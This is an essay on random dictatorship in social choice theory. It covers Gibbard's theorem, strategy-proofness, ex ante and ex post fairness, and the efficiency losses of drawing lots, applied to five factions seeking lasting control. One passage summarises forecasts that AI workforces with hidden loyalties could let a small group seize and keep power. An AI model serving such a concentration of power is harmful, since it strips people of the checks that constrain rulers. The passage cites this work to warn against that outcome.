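# Choosing Who Rules by Lot: Random Dictatorship and Fairness Before and After the Draw

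## What a lottery over rulers is, and what has to be judged

A random dictatorship makes a group decision by picking one member by chance and following that member's preference. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision, has examined it since around 1970, mostly as a voting rule for ordinary choices. A group can also use the same method to fill an office, which makes the draw a lottery over rulers. The winner then gains power and goes on making decisions long after the draw.

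Imagine five factions, A to E, that must settle who will hold lasting control over their common future. None can defeat the other four, each would rather rule than be ruled, and their talks have failed. Somebody proposes drawing one of the five names from a hat. That faction will govern, with no later election and no second draw. The proposal is appealing because nobody has to agree about whose values are best, and a rich faction has no better chance than a poor one. But it gives one faction complete and permanent control.

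### The terms

The *alternatives* are the possible results, exactly one of which will happen. In this case they are "A rules", "B rules" and so on. A *lottery* gives each alternative a probability, and the probabilities add up to one; the hat gives each faction's rule a probability of 1/5. The philosopher Gibbard (1977) used these notions in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* to set up the theory of voting with chance.

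*Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose each of five factions assigns a utility of 100 to its own rule and 10 to any rival's. The draw then has an expected utility of 1/5 × 100 + 4/5 × 10 = 28 for each faction. The utilities represent more than the order of a faction's preferences, so a faction that assigns 55 to some other arrangement is indifferent between that arrangement and a coin toss between ruling and being ruled by a rival.

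*Risk aversion* means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average amount. A risk-averse faction would take a fifth of the world's resources for certain over a one-in-five chance of all of them, though both average a fifth. Economists usually build this caution into the utilities. If utility grows with the square root of the share, the certain fifth has a utility of about 0.45, while the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.2. It is disputed whether this captures all the caution a reasonable person may have, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) includes risk aversion among four challenges to expected utility theory.

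The *evaluator* is the impartial judge who ranks proposals on everyone's behalf and takes no part in the draw. The evaluator can judge a proposal *ex ante*, before the draw, by the chances each person has, or *ex post*, after the draw, by what each person has got. The five factions are equal ex ante, at 28 each, but ex post one has 100 and the other four have 10 each.

### Drawing a ballot and drawing a ruler

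A random dictatorship is a rule that draws one person with fixed probabilities and adopts that person's top choice. It is "uniform" if everyone has the same chance of being drawn. Gibbard's version is to put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and adopt the alternative at the top of it. A random dictatorship is one example of what he called a *decision scheme*, a rule that turns everyone's rankings into a probability for each alternative. Under the uniform version, each alternative's probability equals its share of first choices. In *Rolling the Dice*, the computer scientist Brandt (2017) gives an example in which three of five voters rank *a* first and two rank *b* first, so *a* wins with probability 3/5 and *b* with probability 2/5.

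Brandt's argument for using chance starts with two people who each want a different one of two options. Any method that picks a winner without chance must favour one of the people or one of the options, while a coin toss favours no person and no option. Gibbard found drawing a ballot from a hat unattractive, but it follows from his work that, with three or more alternatives and no ties in the rankings, only random dictatorships are both *strategy-proof* and *ex post efficient*. A method is strategy-proof if nobody can raise their own expected utility by misreporting their preferences. It is ex post efficient if an alternative has no chance of winning whenever there is another that everyone ranks above it.

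People with an equal chance of having their ballot drawn can still have unequal chances of getting their way. Saunders (2010) stresses this in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, which discusses the same procedure under the name lottery voting. If seven members of a group of ten want the same thing, every member has a 1/10 chance of being decisive, but the seven have a 7/10 chance of getting what they want. For the five factions, the two chances are the same because each faction wants a different ruler. The two chances would differ if B and C were content to live under each other.

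The lotteries discussed so far each decide a single matter. The group draws one ballot at random and does what it says. It draws again for the next matter, so a minority that lost the first decision may win the second. Saunders has this kind of direct decision in mind. He allows that a group could use the method to appoint a representative, but notes that this raises other concerns, including the make-up of the whole body of representatives. Many separate draws would tend to average out in a parliament of several hundred members, but a lottery over rulers picks one ruler in a single draw.

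Much of the theory of drawing a ballot at random also applies to drawing a ruler, as long as the alternatives are the names of the possible rulers. If each faction ranks itself first, drawing a ballot and drawing a name produce the same lottery. No faction can gain by misstating whom it wants to rule, since its ballot matters only if it is drawn, and a lie would then replace its favourite with someone else. The draw also cannot select a ruler whom everyone ranks below some other ruler, because the winner ranked itself first. The expected-utility calculations carry over too, provided each faction can assign a utility to living under each of the others.

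But people also care about what the ruler will do, not only about who the ruler is. If the options on the list are complete plans for the future instead of names, the same results require the extra assumption that the winner simply enacts whatever was their top choice at the time of the draw. This is a strong assumption, because the winner has to know what they want, still want it once in power, and be able to carry it out. These problems don't arise when a ballot is drawn, because it has already been filled in.

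Ex post efficiency is no longer guaranteed, because a ruler whose aims drift in office may bring about a future that everyone, including the ruler's earlier self, once ranked below another available future. Strategy-proofness covers only the rankings people submit, not their promises about how they would govern. If the other four will agree to the draw only if they believe A would rule gently, A has a strong reason to sound gentle. Gibbard also fixed the list of alternatives before anyone voted, but a ruler who governs for generations will face options that nobody ranked, and create some of them. Departures from the assumption can also be for the better, since a winner might learn something or strike a bargain with the losers that leaves everybody better off.

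### One office, shared consequences

There are two different things at stake in the hat, and they behave differently under chance.

One is the office, which only one faction can hold, so A's win is a loss for B, C, D and E. Everybody knows before the draw that one faction will win and four will lose, and the slip only determines which one wins.

The other is the set of consequences of the ruler's values, and these affect all five factions alike. If the winner blunders into a ruinous war, the other four live through it too, and if the winner governs wisely, they all benefit. Suppose two of the factions would govern well enough to give everyone a well-being of 80, while the other three would govern badly and leave everyone at 30. Each faction then faces a 2/5 chance of 80 and a 3/5 chance of 30, an average of 50, and whichever faction wins, all five end up with the same well-being.

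*Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) illustrates the difference with a lifeboat example. Four passengers are on a sinking boat, and the only lifeboat is built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, so that two passengers certainly live and two certainly die. Or he can let all four climb in, and the overloaded lifeboat will then sink with probability 1/2 and drown everyone. Under both plans, each passenger has a 1/2 chance of dying and the expected number of deaths is two. Someone who wants above all to avoid a catastrophe will choose the lots, while someone who thinks it fairer for people to share a fate will choose the crowded boat. Someone who cares about neither has no reason to prefer one plan to the other. In a lottery over rulers, the office resembles the places drawn by lot, because only one person gets it, and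 the consequences of the ruler's values resemble the crowded boat, because everyone lives with them.

In *Assessing risky social situations*, the economist Fleurbaey (2009) argues that an evaluator should treat the two kinds of risk differently. When the pattern of winners and losers is known in advance, as it is with the office, the evaluator should look at that pattern and may count its inequality against the proposal. When everyone ends up equal whatever happens, the evaluator should follow their shared expected utility, because the population is then like a single person taking a risk.

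One objection is that a risk shared by everybody can ruin everybody at once, and that an evaluator should avoid this even if doing so lowers expected utility. Fleurbaey suspects that this intuition is compelling because people fear that a catastrophe for one generation will endanger the existence of the next. He argues that this fear gives no separate reason for caution once the evaluation includes later generations. This reply is uncomfortable for lasting control, because the later generations must then be counted, and there may be a great many of them.

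In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that spreading risks more equally always conflicts with avoiding catastrophes. His result does not apply directly here. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* points out that Keeney assumed one person's risk is independent of another's, but under a single ruler, people's risks are about as dependent as risks can be.

Office and its consequences can't be completely separated, though. When a ruler governs for the benefit of their own faction, some of the consequences become spoils that go to whichever faction holds office. Factions may also disagree about what a good future is. If A wants a devout society and B a secular one, A's victory isn't good luck for both of them, however competently A governs. The shared consequences are those that all five would count as good or bad no matter who brought them about, including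 peace, health, survival and probably much else. Whether the draw looks fair depends greatly on how large this shared part is compared with the rest.

### Why the question concerns the long-term future

Ancient Athens filled offices by lot, but no city could have given anyone permanent control. Rulers died, and while they lived they needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Several writers in 2025 and 2026 argue that advanced AI could remove these limits.

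*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could put power in the hands of a few people. Large undertakings have always required many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and a leader had to persuade them that the work was at least acceptable. An AI workforce would let a small group carry out such projects without so many people. If AI also took over the research that improves AI, one developer might pull far ahead of the rest. The organisation describes several ways a few people could then come to make all the important decisions, including seizing the government and accumulating wealth. This need not look like a coup. In a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and voters grow richer while a small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy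 and investment behind the scenes.

Some writers argue that such control would be hard to undo, which makes this a question about the long term. Strikes and uprisings work because rulers need people's labour and fear their force, and 80,000 Hours argues that neither would have much effect in a fully automated economy with an automated army. A dictator's death might not help either, since AI systems could go on pursuing the dictator's aims. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reaches a similar conclusion. Dictators now depend on supporters, but a single person with a loyal AI workforce could replace all of them, including the closest allies, and might stay in power indefinitely. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, published on OpenAI's blog but written in a personal capacity, Ball (2026) called concentration of power the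 largest and most serious category of risk in the long run, arguing that power may soon stop depending on the cooperation of many people.

These are forecasts, and 80,000 Hours calls extreme concentration "far from guaranteed", since AI might turn out less powerful than expected, competitors might catch up, or existing institutions might hold. Both organisations want to prevent such concentration, and they recommend audits for hidden loyalties in AI systems, closer oversight and wider access to the best models. A lottery is worth considering only if these efforts fall short and several parties are close enough to lasting control that each fears the others will take it.

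If the forecasts are right, they also make it easier to assume that the winner will be able to enact their top choice. A ruler who depends on reluctant generals and officials seldom gets what they would most like, but one who depends on nobody could get very close to it. The winner's aims may still change, since 80,000 Hours also warns that people who start out with good intentions may abandon them once their power is secure.

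### The tests

Anyone judging the five factions' proposal must first ask which drawing rule to use and whether its resistance to lying is worth having. The next question is whether the draw is *ex ante efficient*, meaning that there is no other lottery or certain compromise that everyone would prefer to it. Fairness must be judged both before and after the draw, and the answers may differ. Attitudes to risk matter because a sure share of the future may be worth far more than a small chance of all of it. The list of candidates matters too, since the worst of them may win. The losers must have reason to accept the result and no means of overturning it. Finally, the lottery may be more useful if nobody ever holds it and it serves instead as the *disagreement point* of a negotiation, which is what each party gets if the talks fail.

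## Choosing the drawing rule: why honest voting leads to random dictatorship

Instead of drawing a name from a hat, the five factions could each rank the possible rulers, and a sensible method of counting might find one that most of them would accept. But voters may have a reason to lie about their rankings, and the count would then be based on false information. Research in the 1970s showed that a voting rule has to draw a ballot at random if it is to make honesty everyone's best policy, whatever their preferences, and also respect unanimous preferences.

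### Voting without chance

Suppose five voters choose among x, y and z. The alternative with the most first choices wins, and ties go to whichever comes first in the alphabet. Two voters rank x first, two rank y first, and the fifth ranks z first, y second and x third. If everyone votes honestly, x and y tie and x wins. The fifth voter does better by pretending to rank y first, because y then wins by three votes to two.

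Other voting rules have the same weakness. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that no significant voting system without chance can rule out this kind of lying, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance is strategy-proof, and three or more alternatives can win, then it is a dictatorship, where one particular voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners.

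With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a voter can lie only by voting for the alternative they like less, which cannot help them. A dictatorship is strategy-proof because the dictator gets whatever they ask for and nobody else's ballot counts.

The theorem doesn't apply to rules that can end in a tie. Gibbard argued that nobody can tell whether such a rule can be manipulated without knowing how the group breaks ties. If the group breaks them by lot, the complete rule is a decision scheme. In his 1977 paper, he therefore asked which decision schemes are strategy-proof.

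### Voting with chance

When a rule uses chance, whether a voter can gain by lying depends on how much they like each alternative as well as on how they rank them. Two people who both rank a over b over c may disagree about whether b for certain is better than a coin toss between a and c. Ballots contain only rankings, so Gibbard counted a scheme as strategy-proof only if no lie would raise a voter's expected utility under any utilities that fit their true ranking. Equivalently, an honest ballot must give the voter at least as good a chance of getting their favourite as any other ballot would, at least as good a chance of getting one of their top two, and so on down the ranking.

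He gave three examples of schemes that meet the standard, and he described all of them as unattractive:

- Draw a ballot from a hat. The economist Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, had already discussed this procedure.
- Collect the ballots, draw two alternatives at random, and use the ballots to decide between those two by majority vote.
- Toss a coin to choose between drawing a ballot and drawing a pair.

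Under the pair vote, a false ranking changes the result only if the draw produces two alternatives that the voter has put in the wrong order and the voter's ballot is decisive. The voter then gets the one they like less. The coin toss gives voters no new reason to lie, because the honest ballot is best whichever way the coin lands. For the same reason, any probability mixture of strategy-proof schemes is strategy-proof.

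Gibbard called a decision scheme *unilateral* if only one voter's ballot can affect the result, and *duple* if only two fixed alternatives can ever win. His main theorem is that every strategy-proof decision scheme is a probability mixture of schemes that are each either unilateral or duple. Drawing a ballot mixes unilateral schemes, one for each voter, and the pair vote mixes duple schemes, one for each pair of alternatives.

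The theorem excludes the kind of scheme many people would want, which uses everyone's ballots to find the best few alternatives and then picks among those by chance. It does allow some odd schemes, such as a unilateral scheme that tosses a coin between its voter's top two alternatives instead of always choosing the first.

### How the proof works

The proof starts with the smallest possible lie, swapping two adjacent entries on a ballot. Suppose a voter ranks x directly above y but submits a ballot with y directly above x. Gibbard showed that if the scheme is strategy-proof, this swap can only move probability from x to y.

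To see why, take an alternative z that the voter ranks below both x and y, and consider the block of alternatives that the voter ranks above z. Swapping x and y doesn't change the block's members. If the swap raised the block's total probability, a voter who cares a great deal about getting something from the block, and hardly at all about which member it is, would gain by making it. If the swap lowered the total, a similar voter with the opposite ranking of x and y would gain by making the reverse swap. So the block's probability stays the same. The same argument applies to the slightly larger block that includes z. Since z's own probability is the difference between the two totals, it can't change either. The probabilities of alternatives above x and y stay the same for the same reason.

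This leaves x and y, whose combined probability is fixed. If raising y on the ballot moved probability from y to x, a voter who truly preferred x would gain by lying. So any probability that moves must go from x to y.

These conditions on swaps are also sufficient for strategy-proofness. A voter can turn a true ballot into any false one through a series of neighbour swaps, each of which raises an alternative above one the voter truly prefers. Each swap can only move probability from a better alternative to a worse one, so the false ballot can't help the voter.

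When voter 1 swaps x and y, the amount of probability that moves depends only on voter 1's own ballot and on how the other voters order x against y. To see why, suppose voter 2 swaps some other pair. That pair leaves out at least one of x and y, say y, so voter 2's swap doesn't change y's probability, whether or not voter 1 has swapped x and y. Voter 1's swap must therefore have the same effect on y's probability whether or not voter 2 swaps the other pair.

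Gibbard then proved that this amount is the sum of two quantities. The first depends only on voter 1's ballot, and quantities of this kind add up to the unilateral schemes in the mixture. The second depends only on how all the voters rank x against y, and quantities of that kind add up to the duple schemes.

### Adding efficiency

With three or more alternatives, also requiring ex post efficiency leaves only the random dictatorships. Gibbard credits this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. The proof eliminates the other parts of the mixture one at a time.

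Suppose the mixture includes a duple scheme in which only x and y can win. If every voter ranks z above both, this scheme still selects x or y, so an alternative that everyone ranks below z could win. Ex post efficiency forbids this, so the mixture can't contain any duple schemes.

Now suppose the mixture includes a unilateral scheme controlled by voter 1 that gives some probability to y, although voter 1 ranks x above y. If all the other voters change their ballots to rank x above y too, y keeps its probability, because the scheme depends only on voter 1's ballot. Everyone now prefers x to y, so this also violates efficiency. Each unilateral scheme must therefore give its voter their first choice, which makes the whole mixture a random dictatorship.

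Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) point out in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* that the corollary still holds if ex post efficiency is weakened to *unanimity*, which requires only that an alternative is certain to win if everyone ranks it first.

A lottery based on Borda scores is strategy-proof but inefficient. With three alternatives, each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. An alternative's probability of winning is its share of all the points. Swapping two adjacent alternatives on an honest ballot only moves one point from the one the voter prefers to the other, so lying never helps. But suppose there are only two voters, and both rank a over b over c. Then a has four points, b has two and c has none, so b wins with probability 1/3 even though both voters prefer a.

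The group would get the same probabilities by drawing a ballot and then adopting its first choice with probability 2/3 and its second with probability 1/3. The waste is easy to see in this version, because a third of the time the group passes over the drawn voter's favourite for no reason.

### Equal chances

Sonnenschein's corollary does not set each voter's chance of being drawn. A draw that picks faction A 96% of the time and each of the others 1% is strategy-proof and ex post efficient. A draw that always picks A also has both properties, so an ordinary dictatorship counts as a random dictatorship.

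*Anonymity*, the requirement that a rule treat all voters equally, singles out the uniform version of random dictatorship. If two voters exchange ballots, each alternative's chance of winning must stay the same, which is possible only if both voters are equally likely to be drawn. Lederer (2025) states in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that the uniform random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof scheme that is both anonymous and unanimous.

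The uniform random dictatorship, the Borda lottery, and the pair vote are all strategy-proof and treat all voters equally, as does a lottery that ignores the ballots and gives every alternative the same chance. People sometimes mistakenly describe the uniform random dictatorship as the only such rule because they leave out the requirement of unanimity or efficiency.

*Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) uses a theorem by Salvador Barberà that describes every strategy-proof scheme that treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally. Each is a mixture of at most two schemes, one that gives an alternative probability according to its position on each ballot and one that gives it probability according to how many voters prefer it to each of its rivals. The uniform random dictatorship is the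 case in which only first places count. Excluding the other cases requires some form of efficiency.

### Utilities and ties

A ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter feels. Faction A's ballot is the same whether A would find B's rule almost as good as its own or nearly unbearable. Ballots that reported utilities would show the difference, but the economist Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that random dictatorships would still be the only strategy-proof and unanimous schemes, provided every voter has a single favourite and there are at least three alternatives. Under these conditions, a unanimous scheme can't use the extra information to find better compromises without rewarding liars.

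Dutta and colleagues gave a simpler proof. Utilities are harder to handle than rankings because swapping two neighbours on a ranking can change only those two alternatives' probabilities, while changing one utility might change the probability of every alternative. Their proof starts with two voters. The first voter's favourite is x, and the second voter's favourite is y but they like x almost as much. If the second voter pretended that x was their favourite, unanimity would make x certain. For honesty to be at least as good, nearly all the probability must go to x and y, since any other result would be noticeably worse for that voter.

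They then show that the first voter's share of the probability is the same whichever alternatives are the two favourites, and that a third alternative can't get any. They extend the result to larger groups by treating two of the voters as one. One step in the version published in 2007 exchanged the order of two limits without justification. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) supplied a different argument for that step in an erratum with the same title.

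Dutta and colleagues show that strategy-proof and unanimous schemes other than random dictatorship exist if a voter who prefers one alternative to another always does so by at least some minimum amount. But as that minimum shrinks towards zero, if such schemes approach a limit, that limit is a random dictatorship. This exception to the result therefore depends on voters being unable to notice small differences in utility.

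Gibbard's theorem assumes that voters can't rank two alternatives equally, and he showed that it fails if they can. His counterexample has a dictator and a "prime henchman". The dictator's first choice wins, but if several alternatives tie for first on the dictator's ballot, the henchman chooses among them. Nobody can gain by lying, yet this rule is not a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes, because the henchman's ballot sometimes matters too.

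A fairer version, called random serial dictatorship, puts all the voters in a random order. Each voter in turn narrows the list to their favourites among the alternatives that remain. This is strategy-proof and ex post efficient, and it is the same as drawing a ballot when there are no ties. But it can still waste probability. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give this example:

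| Voter | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a and c tied, then b, then d |
| 2 | b and d tied, then a, then c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

Random serial dictatorship gives a and b a probability of 5/12 each, and c and d a probability of 1/12 each. All four voters would get higher expected utility from a coin toss between a and b, whatever utilities they attach to their rankings. The original lottery is still ex post efficient, because no alternative is worse than another for everyone.

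Brandl and colleagues considered rules that treat voters equally and alternatives equally, and that match the uniform random dictatorship when everyone has a single favourite. They proved that with at least four voters and four alternatives, any such rule must either be open to manipulation or sometimes produce a lottery that another lottery beats for everyone in this way. The five factions would face this problem if B and C, say, were indifferent about which of them ruled.

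### Asking for a little less

A tiny chance of a bad result might be acceptable if it allowed a much better rule. Brandt and colleagues tested this by treating any strategy-proof scheme as a mix that uses a random dictatorship with some probability, possibly zero, and another strategy-proof scheme the rest of the time. For example, the Borda lottery with three alternatives uses a random dictatorship with probability 1/3. Otherwise, it draws a ballot and tosses a coin between that ballot's top two alternatives.

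They found that efficiency depends almost entirely on the random dictatorship part. An alternative is *dominated* if there is another alternative that everyone ranks above it. If a strategy-proof scheme with *m* ≥ 3 alternatives has no random dictatorship part, then for some ballots it gives a dominated alternative a probability of at least 1/*m*, which is no better than ignoring the ballots and picking an alternative uniformly at random.

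A strategy-proof scheme that allows only a little inefficiency must still be close to a random dictatorship. With *m* alternatives, a strategy-proof scheme that never gives a dominated alternative a probability above (1 − ε)/*m* must use a random dictatorship with probability at least ε. With five alternatives, keeping that probability to 2% or less means using a random dictatorship at least 90% of the time.

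Under a random dictatorship, an alternative that 99 of 100 voters rank first can still lose, so a group might instead try a rule that leaves less to chance. But Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that such a rule, if it satisfies a unanimity condition, is either open to manipulation or dictatorial.

The remaining option is to relax the honesty requirement, which allows new rules. Lederer studies rules that have to prevent lying only by voters with certain kinds of utilities. One of his rules selects an alternative outright if all but *k* voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot.

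In an example with *k* = 1 and five voters, three rank x first, the fourth ranks z first, x second and w last, and the fifth ranks w first. If everyone is honest, x has a 3/5 chance and z and w have 1/5 each. The fourth voter can make x certain by pretending to rank it first. This replaces a 1/5 chance of z and a 1/5 chance of w with x, so it helps the fourth voter only if they prefer x to w by more than they prefer z to x. No one gains by lying under this rule as long as everyone likes their favourite much more than their second choice.

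Conversely, Lederer also proved that if voters must have no reason to lie even when they are nearly indifferent between their top two alternatives, no ex post efficient rule can guarantee an alternative a probability much higher than its share of first choices.

Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, relax the honesty requirement in another way. They count a lie as successful only if it raises the voter's expected utility under every set of utilities that fits the voter's ranking. This allows a large family of new schemes. One gives each alternative a probability proportional to some power of the number of voters who rank it first. If three voters rank *a* first and two rank *b* first, *a* wins with probability 60% when a ballot is drawn at random, and about 98% when the tenth power is used.

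The weaker standard rules out fewer lies, though. Voters usually know something about the strength of their own preferences, so they have reason to tell a lie that benefits them under their actual utilities, even if it would not under others. The improvement also depends on strict rankings. Brandt and Lederer give a new proof that, when voters may rank alternatives equally, no scheme can satisfy even this standard while treating voters and alternatives equally and being ex ante efficient.

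If each of the five factions ranked itself first, both of these new rules would give every faction a 1/5 chance, as the hat does. No faction would have four of the five first choices, and five equal numbers stay equal when raised to any power.

### When only some preferences are possible

All of these theorems assume that voters might have any preferences, or nearly any. If some preferences can be ruled out in advance, better rules may be available.

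The best-known case is *single-peaked* preferences. The alternatives lie along a line, and each voter has an ideal point and likes alternatives less the further they are from it on either side. Suppose the factions must decide what share of the world's resources to keep for later generations, and their ideal shares are 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%. If they adopt the average, 42%, the faction that wants 90% can raise it to 44% by asking for 100%. If they adopt the median, 30%, that faction can't raise it by asking for more. It could change the median only by asking for less than 30%, which would lower it. The median rule is strategy-proof and efficient, uses no chance and has no dictator.

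The factions might also lie along a line, for example from the most devout to the most secular, with each preferring rulers closer to itself. The median rule would then give control to the middle faction with certainty. But this works only if a single line captures everything the factions disagree about. Dutta and colleagues cite their earlier work showing that random dictatorship can return when alternatives vary in two or more dimensions, even if every voter still has one ideal point and well-behaved preferences around it. Competing plans for the long-term future would surely differ in more than one dimension.

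A different restriction, that each faction ranks itself first, fits the factions better and weakens the case for random dictatorship. No possible ruler is then dominated, so every lottery over the possible rulers is ex post efficient. That includes the Borda lottery, which is also strategy-proof.

With five alternatives, the Borda lottery gives the choices on each ballot four, three, two, one and zero points, from first to last. Suppose every faction ranks itself first, every faction but E ranks E second, and every faction but A ranks A last. E then has 16 of the 50 points and A has 4, so E rules with probability 32% and A with probability 8%. The hat would give each of them 20%. B can't gain by moving E down its ballot, because that would only shift probability from E to rulers B likes less. B can't raise its own chance either, because it already ranks itself first.

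So the factions could use a voting rule that favours widely acceptable rulers and still have no reason to lie on their ballots. Under such a rule, a faction's chances would depend partly on the others' opinions of it, so it would have more reason to make soothing promises before the vote. The factions would also no longer have equal chances. These may be good reasons to prefer drawing from the hat, but they aren't part of Gibbard's theorem.

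The argument depends on the list of candidates. If the list included outsiders, or detailed plans instead of names, some alternatives might be dominated, and the Borda lottery might select one of them.

### Choosing a shortlist first

A group can vote to produce a shortlist and choose a single winner from it later. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, study rules for selecting the shortlist, possibly by chance. Voters judge a shortlist by the expected utility of the final result, so their judgment depends on how likely they think each option on it is to win.

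If voters may hold different beliefs about which members of a shortlist are likely to win, every strategy-proof and unanimous rule is again a random dictatorship. Such a rule always produces a shortlist of one, the favourite of a randomly drawn voter.

More rules are possible if everyone treats the members of a shortlist as equally likely to win. With four or more alternatives, the possible rules are *random bi-dictatorships*, which draw a pair of voters with fixed probabilities and put both of their favourites on the shortlist. The two voters in a pair may be the same person, so an ordinary random dictatorship is a special case. Karmokar and colleagues found a wider class only for exactly three alternatives and at least four voters, where an alternative's chance can depend in more complicated ways on which group of voters ranks it first.

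For the five factions, this changes the procedure more than the odds. Suppose they draw two factions at random, with every pair equally likely, and then toss a coin to choose between them. Each faction has a 2/5 chance of reaching the shortlist and a 1/2 chance of winning from there, so its overall chance is 1/5.

### What honesty costs

Gibbard regarded his theorem as bad news. He judged any mixture of unilateral and duple schemes to be "grossly defective" for community decisions, and concluded that a group could rule out manipulation only by giving up far too much. Such schemes either ignore every ballot but one or consider only two alternatives. A further corollary adds another drawback, since a strategy-proof scheme with three or more alternatives can be ex ante efficient only if it is an outright dictatorship.

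Some later writers view the 1977 result more favorably. Brandt calls it "much more positive" than the theorem for voting without chance. Under that theorem, an efficient and strategy-proof rule has to give all the power to one known person, whereas a rule that uses chance can give everyone an equal share. He notes that people already use the uniform random dictatorship to assign objects fairly, but expects that electing a political leader by lottery "would probably be controversial".

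However, Brandt and Lederer still describe the strategy-proof rules as rather unattractive, because their results vary so much and they fail to find good compromises. Lederer thinks they rely too much on chance for many uses. He cites a result that every strategy-proof scheme has some chance of selecting an alternative that all but one of the voters rank last. In a lottery over rulers, that alternative could be the faction that the other four fear most.

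Brandt's reading seems right for small, repeated decisions, such as who gets which office or where a group eats lunch, because an unlucky result does little harm. Gibbard's seems closer to the truth for a single draw that permanently settles who rules.

The theorem shows what a group must accept if it wants honest voting, but not that random dictatorship is just. Its conditions are that nobody gains by lying and that no dominated alternative wins, and an ordinary dictatorship satisfies both. Equal treatment is a separate condition, and it covers only the chance of being drawn, without limiting what the winner may do to the losers. Strategy-proof voting is valuable when a group needs to learn what its members want, but it is less useful here because everyone already knows which ruler each of the five factions would put first.

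## Checking what the draw wastes: compromises that everyone would prefer

A random dictatorship is ex post efficient, so it never picks an alternative when everyone prefers some other one. But this property concerns only pairs of alternatives, so everyone can still prefer a guaranteed compromise to the lottery as a whole.

Suppose two voters must choose among x, y and z. The first voter likes x best and the second likes y best. Each gives their own favourite a utility of 1, the other's favourite 0, and z 0.9. Drawing a ballot gives x and y a probability of 1/2 each, so each voter has an expected utility of 0.5. If they adopted z, each would have 0.9. The draw is ex post efficient, because nothing dominates an alternative that somebody likes best, but it isn't ex ante efficient, because both voters would prefer z to the draw.

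The gap grows with the number of voters. If n voters have n different favourites and share z as their second choice, the draw is worth 1/n to each voter, while z is still worth 0.9. For each of the five factions, the draw is worth 0.2 and z is worth 0.9, or 28 and 91 on the earlier scale, where ruling is worth 100 and being ruled is worth 10. The compromise could be a shared council, a caretaker whom nobody puts first, or even one of the five factions, if the other four would find its rule nearly as good as their own.

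Brandt and colleagues make the same criticism, that random dictatorships "do not allow for compromise". The rule uses only the first choice on each ballot, so z gets no probability however good it is. This does no harm if z is bad. If z were worth only 0.1 to each faction, all five would be right to prefer the draw, even though their rankings would be the same as if z were good. The draw also wastes nothing if the list contains only the five names and each faction dislikes all its rivals equally.

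### Why changing the odds doesn't help

Gibbard proved that the problem cannot be removed by adjusting each voter's chance in the draw or by using another strategy-proof scheme that gives z some probability. By the second corollary of his theorem, a strategy-proof decision scheme with at least three alternatives is an outright dictatorship if it always produces an ex ante efficient lottery.

The proof first shows that ex ante efficiency implies ex post efficiency. If a lottery gives some probability to a dominated alternative, moving that probability to the alternative everyone prefers makes everyone better off. So by Sonnenschein's corollary, the scheme must be a random dictatorship.

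Suppose that faction A has a 20% chance of being drawn. A's favourite is x, and everyone else's favourite is y. The draw gives A an expected utility of 0.2 and the others 0.8. If a compromise z is worth 0.3 to A and 0.9 to the others, everyone would prefer a guaranteed z to the draw. The same construction works for any odds unless one voter is certain to be drawn, since z only has to be worth slightly more to A than A's chance of being drawn, and slightly more to the others than their combined chance. For example, if A is drawn 96% of the time, everyone prefers z when it is worth 0.97 to A and 0.05 to the others.

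Gibbard's condition is very demanding because the lottery has to be efficient under every set of utilities that fits the rankings. In the two-voter example, only choosing x for certain or y for certain satisfies it. If z gets any probability, z might be worth almost nothing to either voter, and both would rather split that probability between x and y. If x and y share all the probability, z might be worth nearly 1 to both voters, and both would rather have z for certain.

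Letting voters report utilities on their ballots doesn't solve the problem. By Hylland's theorem, any strategy-proof and unanimous scheme that uses such ballots is still a random dictatorship, and the compromise example rules out every random dictatorship except those in which the same voter always decides.

A group therefore can't have equal chances, honesty and ex ante efficiency together. A dictatorship gives up equal chances, and the uniform random dictatorship gives up efficiency. A group that wants both equal chances and efficiency must accept a rule that sometimes rewards lying. For example, it could ask everyone for their utilities and adopt the alternative with the highest total. Suppose one compromise is worth 0.9 to the first voter and 0.7 to the second, and another is worth 0.7 to the first and 0.95 to the second. If both voters are honest, the second compromise wins by 1.65 to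 1.6. But if the first voter claims that the second compromise is worth only 0.6 to them, its total falls to 1.55 and the first compromise, which they prefer, wins.

### How large the loss can be

Computer scientists measure this kind of loss by a rule's *distortion*, which is the social cost of the outcome the rule chooses divided by the social cost of the best alternative, in the worst case over all sets of costs consistent with the ballots. Social cost is the total cost to all voters, or the expected total if the rule uses chance.

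Without further assumptions, the ratio has no upper limit. Researchers therefore often assume that voters and alternatives are points in a common space, such as a map or a set of political dimensions, and that a voter's dissatisfaction with an alternative equals the distance between them. The rule uses only the rankings. The assumption helps because distances satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

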